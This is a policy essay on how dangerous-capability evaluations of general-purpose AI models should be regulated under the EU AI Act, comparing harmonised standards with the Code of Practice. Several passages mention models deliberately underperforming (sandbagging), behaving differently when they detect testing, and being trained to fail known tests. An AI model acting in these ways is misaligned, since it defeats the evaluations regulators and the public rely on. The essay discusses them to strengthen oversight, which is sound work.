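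A more serious difficulty is that the science is unsettled. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" and observe that most existing standards on AI risk were written for narrow systems. They distinguish problems on which experts disagree, problems where new safety practices conflict with established risk management, and problems where firms fail to apply what experts already accept. A standard could help with the last of these almost immediately. It cannot create scientific consensus, although drafting it might show where consensus is missing.

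Drafting standards would also force people to agree on terms. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, uses "capability elicitation" for what NIST, the US standards institute, calls "performance optimisation". It uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, but notes that others call this a "benchmark" and reserve "evaluation" for the whole exercise.

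Such differences can change what a provider's report means. Under the network's definition, elicitation does not always aim to find the most a model can do, so a provider that brought out only the performance a typical user would see and one that spent months looking for the model's limits could both truthfully report that they had carried out elicitation. A drafting committee would have to choose one meaning or define two terms. JTC 21 already has a project of this sort for AI systems generally, a revision of the international standard ISO/IEC 25059. According to its catalogue entry, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059 rev*, the project provides consistent terminology for specifying, measuring and evaluating the quality of AI systems.

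### Keeping the test out of the standard

Listing the tests is the obvious way to write an evaluation standard, but a fixed list goes out of date quickly. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) shows what such a list could look like. It translates the AI Act's duties into technical requirements and attaches a suite of benchmarks that follows the structure of the Act, which gives engineers tests to run. However, "Static safety benchmarks will become obsolete as models advance," Vanschoren writes, and Paskov and colleagues call standards without a way to adapt "potentially even harmful".

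The usual answer is to separate the parts of a standard that age slowly from the parts that age fast. Bisconti and Galisai propose a version of this for AI systems. A general standard would set out the process and the evidence a provider must produce, and separate profiles for hospitals, railways and so on would set the thresholds. For model evaluation the more useful division is probably by speed of change:

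| Layer | What it fixes | Example for a test of hacking ability | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The steps a provider takes and records | Describe the feared attack before choosing tasks | Ordinary revision of the standard |
| Performance condition | What any test must be able to do | Show that the test detects the ability in someone who has it | Ordinary revision, probably seldom |
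| Replaceable test | The tasks, tools and scoring | A particular set of 200 tasks | Experts swap it in a separate document |

The performance condition is the least familiar layer, but EU law already has something like it for medical tests. Pouget and Zuhdi describe the Commission's common specifications for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. These specifications set how many experiments the manufacturer must run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, which metrics to record, and which thresholds the test must exceed. A new test that exceeds the thresholds does not first have to be added to a list.

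AI researchers have begun to propose similar conditions. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) set eight dimensions that every evaluation must consider, such as safety and robustness, and let evaluators choose the instruments. Every score must include a measure of its uncertainty. The framework also includes separate checks on the test itself. A benchmark no longer counts for a given model if its measured contamination, meaning overlap with the model's training data, reaches 0.40. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet validated the framework in practice, so this threshold is only a proposal.

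The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes how staff of the Centre and the AI Office suggested adapting proportionality, a general principle of EU law, to AI evaluations. An evaluation is suitable if it gives enough information about a specific risk. It is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation gives comparable information. The information must also be worth the burden. The staff wrote in a personal capacity, but a provider could already use these criteria to defend its choice of test. A standard could go further and require the provider to document how that test compares with the alternatives.

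Someone would still have to maintain the list of replaceable tests. Vanschoren suggests that expert groups review benchmarks about every six months and that the rules allow better assessment techniques to replace old ones. The maintainers could also keep the tasks secret. NIST is trying this in a new programme that, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

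If the cited standard contains only the process and the performance condition, the presumption of conformity applies to them and not to any test on the separate list. A provider that used a listed test would still have to show that it met the conditions. Experts could drop a bad test within weeks without any change to the Official Journal, but providers would lose some of the certainty that makes standards attractive.

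### One clause, written twice

The two clauses below are the author's illustration and come from no actual draft. Both concern whether a model can break into computer networks without human help. The first names a benchmark and a score:

> The provider shall test the model on the 200 tasks of Benchmark X, version 1.2, and shall allow ten attempts at each task. If the model solves fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks, the provider may record that the model lacks the capability.

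The second sets conditions on the method:

An evaluation standard could require a provider to describe, before testing, who might misuse the model, what they might attack, and which steps of the attack the model could carry out. The provider would have to choose tasks that represent those steps, and two network-security specialists who do not work on the model's development would have to confirm the choice in writing. Before relying on a low score, the provider would have to show that the test detects the capability where it exists: human specialists, or another system that demonstrably has the capability, would have to solve at least 80 per cent of the same tasks. Using tasks that do not count towards the final score, the provider would have to improve the prompts, tools and number of attempts until three successive improvements together raised the score by less than two percentage points.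 It would have to report the final score with a 95 per cent confidence interval and use the upper end in its risk assessment. It would also have to keep the tasks, settings and complete logs so that the AI Office could repeat the test.

The benchmark clause is much easier to apply. An inspector can check compliance in an afternoon, and providers' scores are comparable. However, the clause has to specify in advance which tasks matter, and a provider that knows the tasks could train its model to refuse or fail them. A provider could also ignore better hacking tools and keep its presumption of conformity until the standards bodies amended the text and the Commission cited the new version.

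The conditions clause would oblige the same provider to try the better tools, because they would probably raise the score by more than two points. The rule on confidence intervals also gives providers a reason to test on more tasks, because they have to base their risk assessment on the upper end of the interval. Suppose a model solves 4 of 50 final tasks, or 8 per cent. If the tasks are a random sample of those that matter, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to about 19 per cent, so the provider has to assume 19 per cent. If the model solves 40 of 500 tasks, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 6 to 11 per cent, so the provider can assume 11 per cent.

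The third condition matters most, because a low score on a dangerous-capability test can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test is broken. Only a comparison with a person or system known to have the ability can distinguish the two. Laboratories can check HIV tests this way because they have blood samples known to be infected. For hacking, skilled people can serve as the comparison. A provider could also train a copy of its model to hide an ability that the testers know it has, and check whether the test finds it. For an ability that no person or system has yet shown, there may be nothing to compare with.

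The conditions clause has drawbacks too. Two providers could comply by using different tests and publish scores that can't be compared. The AI Office would have to judge whether the specialists were independent and the tasks representative, although the Commission's reviewers look for standards that leave no room for arbitrary choices. The 80 per cent, the three improvements and the two points are only examples. A committee would need to gather evidence to set the actual figures, which is a reason to start early.

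### How software safety standards deal with the limits of testing

Engineers have already written standards for products they cannot test exhaustively. Suppose a rule allows the software in a control system one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation. A laboratory would have to run one machine for more than 11,000 years to expect one failure, and a fault may only appear after a combination of inputs that nobody thought to try.

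The international standard IEC 61508 covers the safety functions of electronic systems and their software, and it also regulates how engineers work. As Pouget and Zuhdi explain, it assigns one of four "safety integrity levels" according to the risk that a failure would pose. A table then lists the measures developers should take at each level, including kinds of testing and development practices. The car industry has adapted this approach in ISO 26262, and makers of medical software have done so in IEC 62304.

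The same reasoning applies to dangerous capabilities, since no finite set of prompts can prove that a model is unable to do something. The link between effort and risk would also transfer fairly easily. Vanschoren proposes that all general-purpose models first go through screening that needs relatively few resources, and that only the more capable ones, or those meant for high-risk uses, undergo resource-intensive tests for particular dangers. A standard could scale the amount of elicitation, the number of tasks and the independence of the testers in the same way.

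The precedent supports regulating how people test, but process rules provide less evidence about a finished AI model than about conventional software. Engineers can break conventional software into simple components, check each one against its specification, and then check the combination, which produces evidence about the program itself. Nobody can yet do this for a large AI model, which Pouget and Zuhdi compare to the human body rather than an engine. They also note that the part of IEC 61508 on software recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems for this reason.

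### What a drafting committee could start from

A committee that began now would have more material than it would have had two years ago. In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark practice, and took comments until the end of March. The draft is voluntary and covers how to define objectives, choose benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces the draft, states that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NIST asked readers which of the draft's practices are established and which are still emerging, much the same question a standards committee would have to answer for each clause.

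A companion publication, AI 800-3, covers statistical uncertainty. NIST used data from 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks to demonstrate generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical methods that can, for example, separate the difficulty of individual questions from random variation between answers. In many cases these methods measured a score's uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A rule on confidence intervals could draw on this work, though a committee would still have to choose a method that smaller evaluators can use.

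The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the NIST draft in its July 2026 guidance, which is mainly for outside evaluators. The network's members include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. Much of the guidance is specific enough to become a clause in a standard. It advises evaluators to split their tasks into a few for exploration, a larger set for adjusting prompts and settings, and a final set that they don't look at until the adjustments are finished. As a rule of thumb, the final set is 20 to 30 per cent of the tasks. The network calls adjusting prompts on the tasks that are later reported "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

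The network also asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off, keep full logs, run several trials per task, and check whether models found a loophole, such as searching for the answers online. A model's answers can vary even with its randomness set to zero, for instance because of how the hosting company groups requests, so a standard cannot require identical outputs from a repeated test. Bisconti and Galisai suggest defining reproducibility as how stable the measured properties are when testers vary the conditions in a controlled way.

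Nearly all of this guidance uses "should". European standards use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, and a presumption of conformity needs requirements. A committee could go through the network's guidance sentence by sentence and decide which recommendations are ready to become requirements. The rule on separate final tasks seems ready, because breaking it distorts any score. Others are less mature. For example, the network leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should put first.

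The network limited the guidance to automated tests, mostly question-and-answer tests of capability. It left out the evaluations that matter most for systemic risk: adversarial testing, evaluations of agents that use tools over many steps, studies of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task. Article 55 expressly requires adversarial testing, so a standard based only on the most settled guidance would omit one of the article's requirements.

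Existing work on AI risk management is broader but less specific. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's risk-management framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894 for developers of these models. It could help with the process layer, such as the description of likely misuse. ISO and IEC have also announced a technical specification, TS 22440, on AI in safety functions. Pouget and Zuhdi describe technical specifications as precursors to standards that standards bodies use while much remains uncertain.

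### Whether process rules only produce paperwork

The main objection is that a provider can follow every process rule without showing that its model is safe. Under the conditions clause above, a provider could write a thin description of the threat, find two agreeable specialists, and try three weak improvements to its prompts. With its file complete, it would benefit from the presumption, even though a determined attacker might find an ability the evaluation missed within a week. Paskov and colleagues concede that standards could create a "false sense of security", especially because it is hard to measure whether they work. The Joint Research Centre has warned standards writers that too many requirements would be highly counterproductive, especially if they are abstract or open.

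Supporters can reply that the provider will produce paperwork anyway, and that a standard would at least make the files comparable and let the AI Office know what they should contain. Compliance with an evaluation standard also only needs to show that the provider tested the model competently, because the duty concerns the provider's conduct.

A better reply is that the performance condition is harder to fake than the process rules. It is met only if human specialists solve 80 per cent of the tasks, and the AI Office can use the logs to repeat the test with better elicitation and so challenge the presumption. This reply depends on the standard containing such conditions. The objection would fully apply to a standard that only required providers to "choose appropriate tests and document the choice".

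Even good test conditions cannot catch every failure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a model may behave differently when it detects signs of testing, and that evaluators cannot rule this out just because the model never mentions being tested. A test that detects hacking skill in human specialists could therefore miss it in a model that performs below its ability.

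Supporters could also propose checking laboratory tests against real incidents. According to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, regulators in aviation and drug safety use incident databases to recalibrate their tests, and the AI Act needs a similar process. A standard could require providers to re-examine any test that failed to predict a serious incident, and to withdraw the test if it was at fault. This would gradually improve tests for common harms such as cyberattacks, but it would do little for biological weapons, where a single incident could be catastrophic.

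## The case for relying on the Code of Practice until methods mature

The opposite view is that a harmonised standard written now would come too early. Once the Commission cites a standard, everyone who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, even if its tests later turn out to miss dangerous abilities. The Code of Practice gives providers guidance without that presumption, and the AI Office can adjust how it applies the Code as evaluation improves.

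People who support parts of this view do so for different reasons. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the think tank Interface, presents the Code as a way to avoid both rules so specific that they "become obsolete before implementation" and rules so vague that companies are unsure how to comply. Prović works at the AI Office, but the brief does not represent the Commission's position. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories recognise that finding the most effective ways to make these models safe "remains an evolving challenge".

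Relying on the Code for now is consistent with supporting standards in principle. In a statement published with their safety chapter and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting say they hope the chapter will be "a starting point for global standards". MLex reported that the Commission wanted to try out the Code before requesting standards for models.

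### How a cited standard could protect a weak test

Suppose a provider follows a cited standard on hacking tests, and outside researchers with better tools later show that its model can do far more than the test results suggested. The provider keeps its presumption of conformity unless the AI Office rebuts it, and other providers can keep using the old tests until the Commission restricts or withdraws the standard's reference.

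A provider that relied on the Code would have to act without waiting for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. One example in the Code is a development that would "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods". The provider then has to redo the outdated parts of its risk assessment.

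A presumption would also weaken providers' reason to look for better tests. Better elicitation costs money and usually raises the score, and a higher score may oblige the provider to add safeguards or delay a release. A provider that already has legal protection gains little from improving its elicitation.

These problems are worst for a standard that names its tests. The layered standard described earlier would avoid much of the damage, because a provider with poor tools would fail its elicitation condition. Those who prefer to wait can reply that nobody yet has the evidence to write such conditions well. For example, a rule that lets providers stop refining their elicitation once further improvements barely raise the score would not catch a model that deliberately underperforms. This reply is convincing for elicitation, but much less so for basic precautions, such as keeping the final test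 tasks separate from those used to adjust prompts. Of the problems that Ziosi and colleagues describe, the argument for waiting applies only to those on which experts disagree.

### Who wrote the Code

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. It chose them for their expertise, availability and lack of financial interests in the outcome, according to Farrell and Emborg (2025), who summarised the process for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Between October 2024 and July 2025 the experts wrote three drafts and a final text. The process had more than a thousand participants, including model providers, academics and civil society organisations.

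The working group on risk assessment, chaired by Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna, handled evaluation. Its vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi, the Oxford researcher who later led the paper on open problems, and Alexander Zacherl, who had worked at the UK AI Safety Institute and DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk.

The chairs left numerical targets (key performance indicators) out of the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March, and told readers not to expect any in the final version. They strengthened the reporting duties instead. The final Code follows the same approach, so it depends heavily on someone reading the reports.

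### What the Code asks of an evaluation

Only the safety and security chapter deals with evaluating dangerous models, and it applies only to models with systemic risk. Under Measure 3.2, signatories must conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" using methods appropriate to the model and the risk. The evaluations must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour. Example methods include question sets, adversarial testing and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task.

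The Code defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available. This definition of state of the art is much more ambitious than the Commission's for high-risk systems. Under the Code, a provider cannot show that a test is state of the art just by showing that its competitors use it.

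Evaluations must also have "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means results are as accurate as possible within the test setting and free of methodological flaws. External validity means results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions. The glossary gives examples of how to show each, such as large samples, repeated runs under varied conditions and reproduction by independent researchers, but signatories may use other methods.

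The rules on elicitation are more demanding. Signatories must use techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately performing below its ability (sandbagging). At a minimum, they must match the effort that relevant misusers could make and the tools and setting of the model's likely use.

Suppose a provider worries that its model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. If its risk scenario involves a well-funded group that could retrain the model to stop it refusing requests, the provider must do such retraining before it tests. If the scenario involves only an amateur typing questions into a chatbot, the minimum testing requirement is far lower. The provider writes the scenario, so it partly sets its own minimum. It must use state-of-the-art techniques in either case, but the AI Office would find it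 easier to prove that a provider ignored its own scenario than what the state of the art was on a given day.

The table separates what the Code fixes from what it leaves to judgement.

| Subject | Firm condition | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | Include open-ended testing; complete a full risk assessment before release | Which evaluations are "at least state-of-the-art" and "appropriate" |
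| Rigour | Ensure internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | How to demonstrate each one |
| Elicitation | Match the misusers in the provider's scenarios and the expected use | Which techniques are state of the art |
| Resources | Give evaluation teams model access, information, time, staff and computing power | How much is "adequate"; 20 business days is an example |
| Outside evaluators | Appoint them unless an exception applies | How much domain expertise and experience is enough |
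| Acceptable risk | For the main listed risks, define measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached | Where the tiers lie and how large a safety margin to add |
| Reporting | Describe methods and results; include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | Which evaluations are relevant, and how much detail is proportionate |

Most of the Code's numerical requirements concern reporting, access and deadlines. The AI Office can check whether a report contains five samples without settling any scientific dispute. But to object to the test itself, it usually has to argue about words such as "appropriate" and "adequate".

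### Outside evaluators and similar models

Signatories must have independent evaluators test the model, in addition to the testing done by their own staff. The evaluators may not depend on the provider financially or operationally, and they need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security. The provider must give them adequate access, information and time.

The first exception covers a provider that searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified outside evaluators. The provider may go ahead without them but must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This rule is sensible while few qualified evaluators exist, though it gives providers little reason to help increase their number.

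The second exception covers a "similarly safe or safer model". A provider may compare a new model with an older reference model. If the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks and nothing else suggests greater risk, the provider can skip outside evaluation, the regular six-monthly report and the public summary. The reference model must have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. A model that qualifies by its release date need not have been assessed under the Code, but the provider must know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

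The exception saves work on small models that add nothing new. But it relies on benchmark scores, the kind of evidence most likely to become outdated. A provider that under-elicits the new model on those benchmarks could also avoid the closer examination that would reveal the mistake. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre brief, Torchio and Goodger (2025) expect the exception to matter less than it seems, because companies want each release to differ from the last.

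After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and they normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. This gives the AI Office a source of evidence that doesn't come from the provider.

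### What reaches the AI Office, and when

Each signatory writes a Model Report before releasing a model. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and explain how the provider ran and scored its evaluations and elicited the model's capabilities. For its most capable models, the provider must normally send an updated report at least every six months.

The AI Office receives the report, normally without redactions, by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the report up to 15 business days later, as long as it supplies an interim report first. Torchio and Goodger criticise this timing because regulators may learn of a new danger only after release. They want providers to share interim reports earlier.

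Supporters of the Code rely on the AI Office to notice weak methods, but under this timetable it generally sees them when customers can already use the model. A toy maker also tests before selling without first sending the results to an inspector, but it uses a test that someone else has already checked.

### Who signed and who declined

Farrell and Emborg's August 2025 list has 25 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM and Aleph Alpha. Google is not on the list, but they mention only Meta and companies based in China as notable absentees. Torchio and Goodger wrote the following month that only one of the largest companies had refused to sign. Meta declined because it feared that signing could harm AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

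xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show compliance with the rules on copyright and transparency by other means. In July 2025, Verfassungsblog had thought it unclear whether the Commission would accept partial signatures.

The safety chapter applies to few of the companies on the list. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers worldwide would have models with systemic risk, and Farrell and Emborg cite an estimate that 11 have models above the Act's computing threshold.

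Signing the Code shows that a company prefers it to proving compliance on its own, but not that the company opposes a standard. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, as enforcement approached, OpenAI described how its safety work matches the Code. This is the company's own account of its compliance, so it is weak evidence that the evaluations are good.

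### How the AI Office has interpreted the Code

For the Code to keep up with the science, the AI Office has to explain what the Code's open terms mean as methods change. It has begun to do this in several ways.

Signatories to the Code and the AI Office discuss particular measures in a taskforce. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how data on the way people use a model after release can supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company argue that its model adds little to the risk that other models already pose. The AI Office accepts them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). The AI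 Office made this substantive decision about acceptable risk without amending the Code.

In its published answers about AI agents, the European Commission also cites the Code's appendix on elicitation as relevant to the models behind them, but calls its views on agents "only preliminary at this stage". A standards committee could not cite preliminary views as requirements, so this kind of guidance is an advantage of the Code.

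The most detailed interpretation concerns management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It analyses the commitment's wording and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses the results to set out priorities and a checklist.

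The Code lists arrangements under which signatories can presume that they have met Measure 8.1, on the division of responsibilities, such as giving a board committee responsibility for oversight. This works similarly to the legal presumption of conformity, though it is not the same thing. The Code has no such list for evaluations, apparently because the drafters did not think they could describe a sound test in enough detail to promise signatories that it would be sufficient.

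Enforcement will show more about how the AI Office interprets the evaluation rules. In late August 2026, it sent providers its first formal requests for information. One set asked about safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, even though both had signed the Code, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

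### Less certainty for providers

The most obvious objection is that a provider can follow the Code carefully and still not know whether it has done enough to comply. The Commission warns in the Code that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Verfassungsblog wrote that the Code's success would depend on whether it reduces the compliance burden and provides legal certainty.

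The phrase "state of the art" causes most of the uncertainty. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, including Ziosi, 2026) examines what it requires. The Future Society, a think tank that helped write the memo, lists in its summary three questions that the Act and the Code leave open: what makes a practice state of the art, who should take part in deciding, and how to settle competing claims. The memo proposes treating the state of the art as the product of a process that involves a wide range of experts. That would help providers, but someone would have to organise the process and record its conclusions, and the result might resemble a standard.

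Supporters of the Code can reply that certainty is not worth having if the test is bad. A provider unsure whether its evaluation is adequate can also ask the AI Office, and other organisations offer practical help. For example, METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a free template for the safety framework the Code requires, with sections on qualified teams, resources and rigorous evaluations.

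Vague wording can also protect weak methods, which supporters of the Code hope to avoid. If the AI Office can't establish what the state of the art was, a provider with a poor test may escape any penalty. But signatories must keep a record of why they chose a method and hand it over on request, so a provider with no good explanation is in a worse position than it would be under a standard, though one with a plausible explanation may not be.

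### Companies' influence on the text

The companies that must follow the Code helped shape it. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, and civil society organisations had a separate one. Torchio and Goodger cite the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission. They conclude that the drafters made significant concessions, particularly in the last few months, when experts in the working groups also complained that the Commission had become less open. The final text left out the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

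Companies did not get everything they wanted in the Code. After the third draft, industry bodies complained about "burdensome" external risk assessments, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The final Code still requires outside evaluation, with some exceptions.

Companies' existing practice also influenced the Code, more subtly. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared an earlier draft with companies' own documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. This overlap makes the Code realistic, but it also suggests that much of the text records what leading companies already said they did. Most of the pressure to do better would then have to come from how the AI Office interprets "state of the art".

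Prović argues that having independent experts weigh comments from a large and varied group could be more accessible and legitimate than standardisation, where participation fees can exclude smaller organisations. However, Torchio and Goodger point out that no EU legislation governs how codes of practice are drafted. The Commission chose an open process in 2024 and could choose a narrower one for the next version.

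### A temporary document without an end date

The Code is meant to serve until a standard exists, but a standard may never be written. Farrell and Emborg expected standards in August 2027 at the earliest, and thought the timing of the Commission's request for them would depend largely on how well the Code worked. The Commission has less reason to request a standard if the Code works well, and a drafting committee has a poor text to start from if it works badly. The Act leaves the Commission considerable freedom over when to make the request.

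This matters less if the Code improves. When the Code was published, its chairs asked the Commission to present a procedure for updating it, with regular reviews, perhaps every two years, emergency changes in very rare cases, and continuous guidance from the AI Office. Prović also called for a formal updating procedure. Torchio and Goodger wrote that the next review was due by 2027 at the latest.

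Reviewing the Code every two years is not much faster than producing a standard, which usually takes about three. The Code's advantage in speed therefore comes mainly from its open wording and the AI Office's guidance, and both depend on staff. The chairs wanted the AI Safety unit to grow to 100 people and asked for a separate team to follow frontier developments. Without such staff, providers will tend to define "state of the art" themselves.

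Turning the Code into a standard would also be difficult. The Commission's reviewers want requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices and do not concern the firm's competence or resources. "At least state-of-the-art" would probably fail the first condition. The appendix that asks for qualified evaluators, enough time and enough computing power would conflict with the second, although these are among the Code's most useful provisions. A committee that copied the parts most likely to pass review would produce rules on samples, reports and deadlines without improving the quality of the evaluations.

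Those who want to wait therefore need a way to tell when methods are mature enough. For example, they could check whether independent teams reproduce one another's results, or whether tests reliably find abilities that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model. Different parts of the field will probably reach that point at different times. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers*, which came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, calls for a more standardised way to define levels of risk but acknowledges that a complete "gold standard" needs further work.

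## The case against leaving these tests to private standards bodies

Some critics object to having a committee of experts write the tests, whether now or later. They argue that public institutions that answer to voters should decide how much risk from an AI model is acceptable and what evidence shows that a model stays within that limit. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and the engineers who draft their standards often work for companies that will have to follow them.

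Most of this criticism concerns high-risk AI systems, because the Commission has not asked JTC 21 for standards on general-purpose models. The criticism applies at least as well to these models, since Article 55 gives a drafting committee less direction than the articles on high-risk systems do.

### How a test contains a decision about risk

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not say what level of capability is dangerous, so it leaves far more to whoever writes the test than toy safety law does. The law on small parts in toys names the age group and the harm, so the committee only had to find a tube that represents a small child's throat. Defenders of the standards system can argue that legislators choose the goal and engineers only work out how to measure it, but that describes the toy standard better than it describes tests under Article 55.

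Suppose a hacking test has 50 tasks. Experts consider a model dangerous if it can solve 20 per cent of all tasks of this kind, and harmless if it can solve only 10 per cent. The 50 tasks are a sample, so luck affects the score. The standard has to say how many tasks a model may solve before its provider must treat it as dangerous. If each task is an independent trial, the binomial distribution gives the chance of each mistake:

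| Most tasks a model may solve and still pass | Chance that the dangerous model passes | Chance that the harmless model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 5% | 38% |
| 7 of 50 | 19% | 12% |
| 9 of 50 | 44% | 2% |

A committee of model providers' employees might prefer a limit of nine, which almost never burdens a harmless model, while a committee of hospital managers who fear cyberattacks might choose five. Neither choice would be a technical mistake. A larger test reduces the conflict. With 200 tasks and a limit of 30, the two chances fall to about 4 and 1 per cent. But somebody has to pay for the extra tasks, and no statistical method can show that danger begins at 20 per cent.

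Legal scholars raised this problem soon after the Commission proposed the AI Act. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) wrote that the real rule-making would arguably take place in standardisation. *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) considered how standards bodies could handle contested ideas such as fairness. The bodies could answer the value questions themselves, but technical discussions tend to exclude the public. They could also write down existing consensus, which Laux and colleagues found to be the usual practice of one major standards body, but this would create a false sense of safety and leave developers to answer the hard questions.

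Laux and colleagues prefer standards that require minimum testing, documentation and public reporting but leave value judgements to people with the legal authority to make them. For the hacking test, such a standard could require the provider to publish its results with the table above, and the AI Office could then set the limit.

In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that legislators should write laws precise enough to leave standards bodies little discretion in interpreting them. It also wants the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's legislative proposals, to check that a proposal does not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. Article 55 would probably fail such a check. Parliament could have written a more precise article, but it would have had to choose the numbers in 2024, when evaluators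 knew even less about how to choose them.

Keeping standards bodies out does not by itself make the decision public. Under the Code of Practice, the provider defines the risk tiers and the safety margin, and the AI Office can object afterwards. Anyone who opposes a standard because private parties would set the limit has the same reason to criticise the Code.

### A cracked youth centre in Dublin

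The Court of Justice has twice had to decide the legal status of harmonised standards, and both judgments strengthen the critics' case.

The first dispute was over crushed stone that Irish Asphalt supplied to James Elliott Construction for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. Elliott spent more than €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt. The contract called for stone that met an Irish standard, the national version of a European harmonised standard, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how much that standard mattered to the case.

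In *James Elliott* (C-613/14), decided on 27 October 2016, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, so the Court can interpret it. A private body writes the standard, but the Commission starts and monitors the work, and the standard's legal effect depends on publication of the reference.

The Court gave the standard less weight in the dispute between the two companies. It held that the standard did not determine how a party had to prove a breach of contract in a national court, and that the presumption attached to it did not settle whether the stone met the quality requirement in Irish sales law. By analogy, a firm that builds a product on a general-purpose model could probably still sue the provider over a defective model, even if the AI Office had to presume that the provider had tested it properly.

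The Court did not have to decide whether anyone could ask it to annul a bad standard, or whether the public could read standards for free. But according to the European Commission, the judgment led it to revise its template for standardisation requests, write guidance for officials who check standards, and move citations of standards from the C series of the Official Journal, for communications, to the L series, for legislation.

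### Who may read a standard

In the second case, Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and Right to Know, an Irish non-profit, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on a test for nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the national standards bodies, which sell such documents. The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal in 2021.

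On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P). It reasoned that people must be able to find out what the law requires, and that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects. It therefore held that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the commercial interests.

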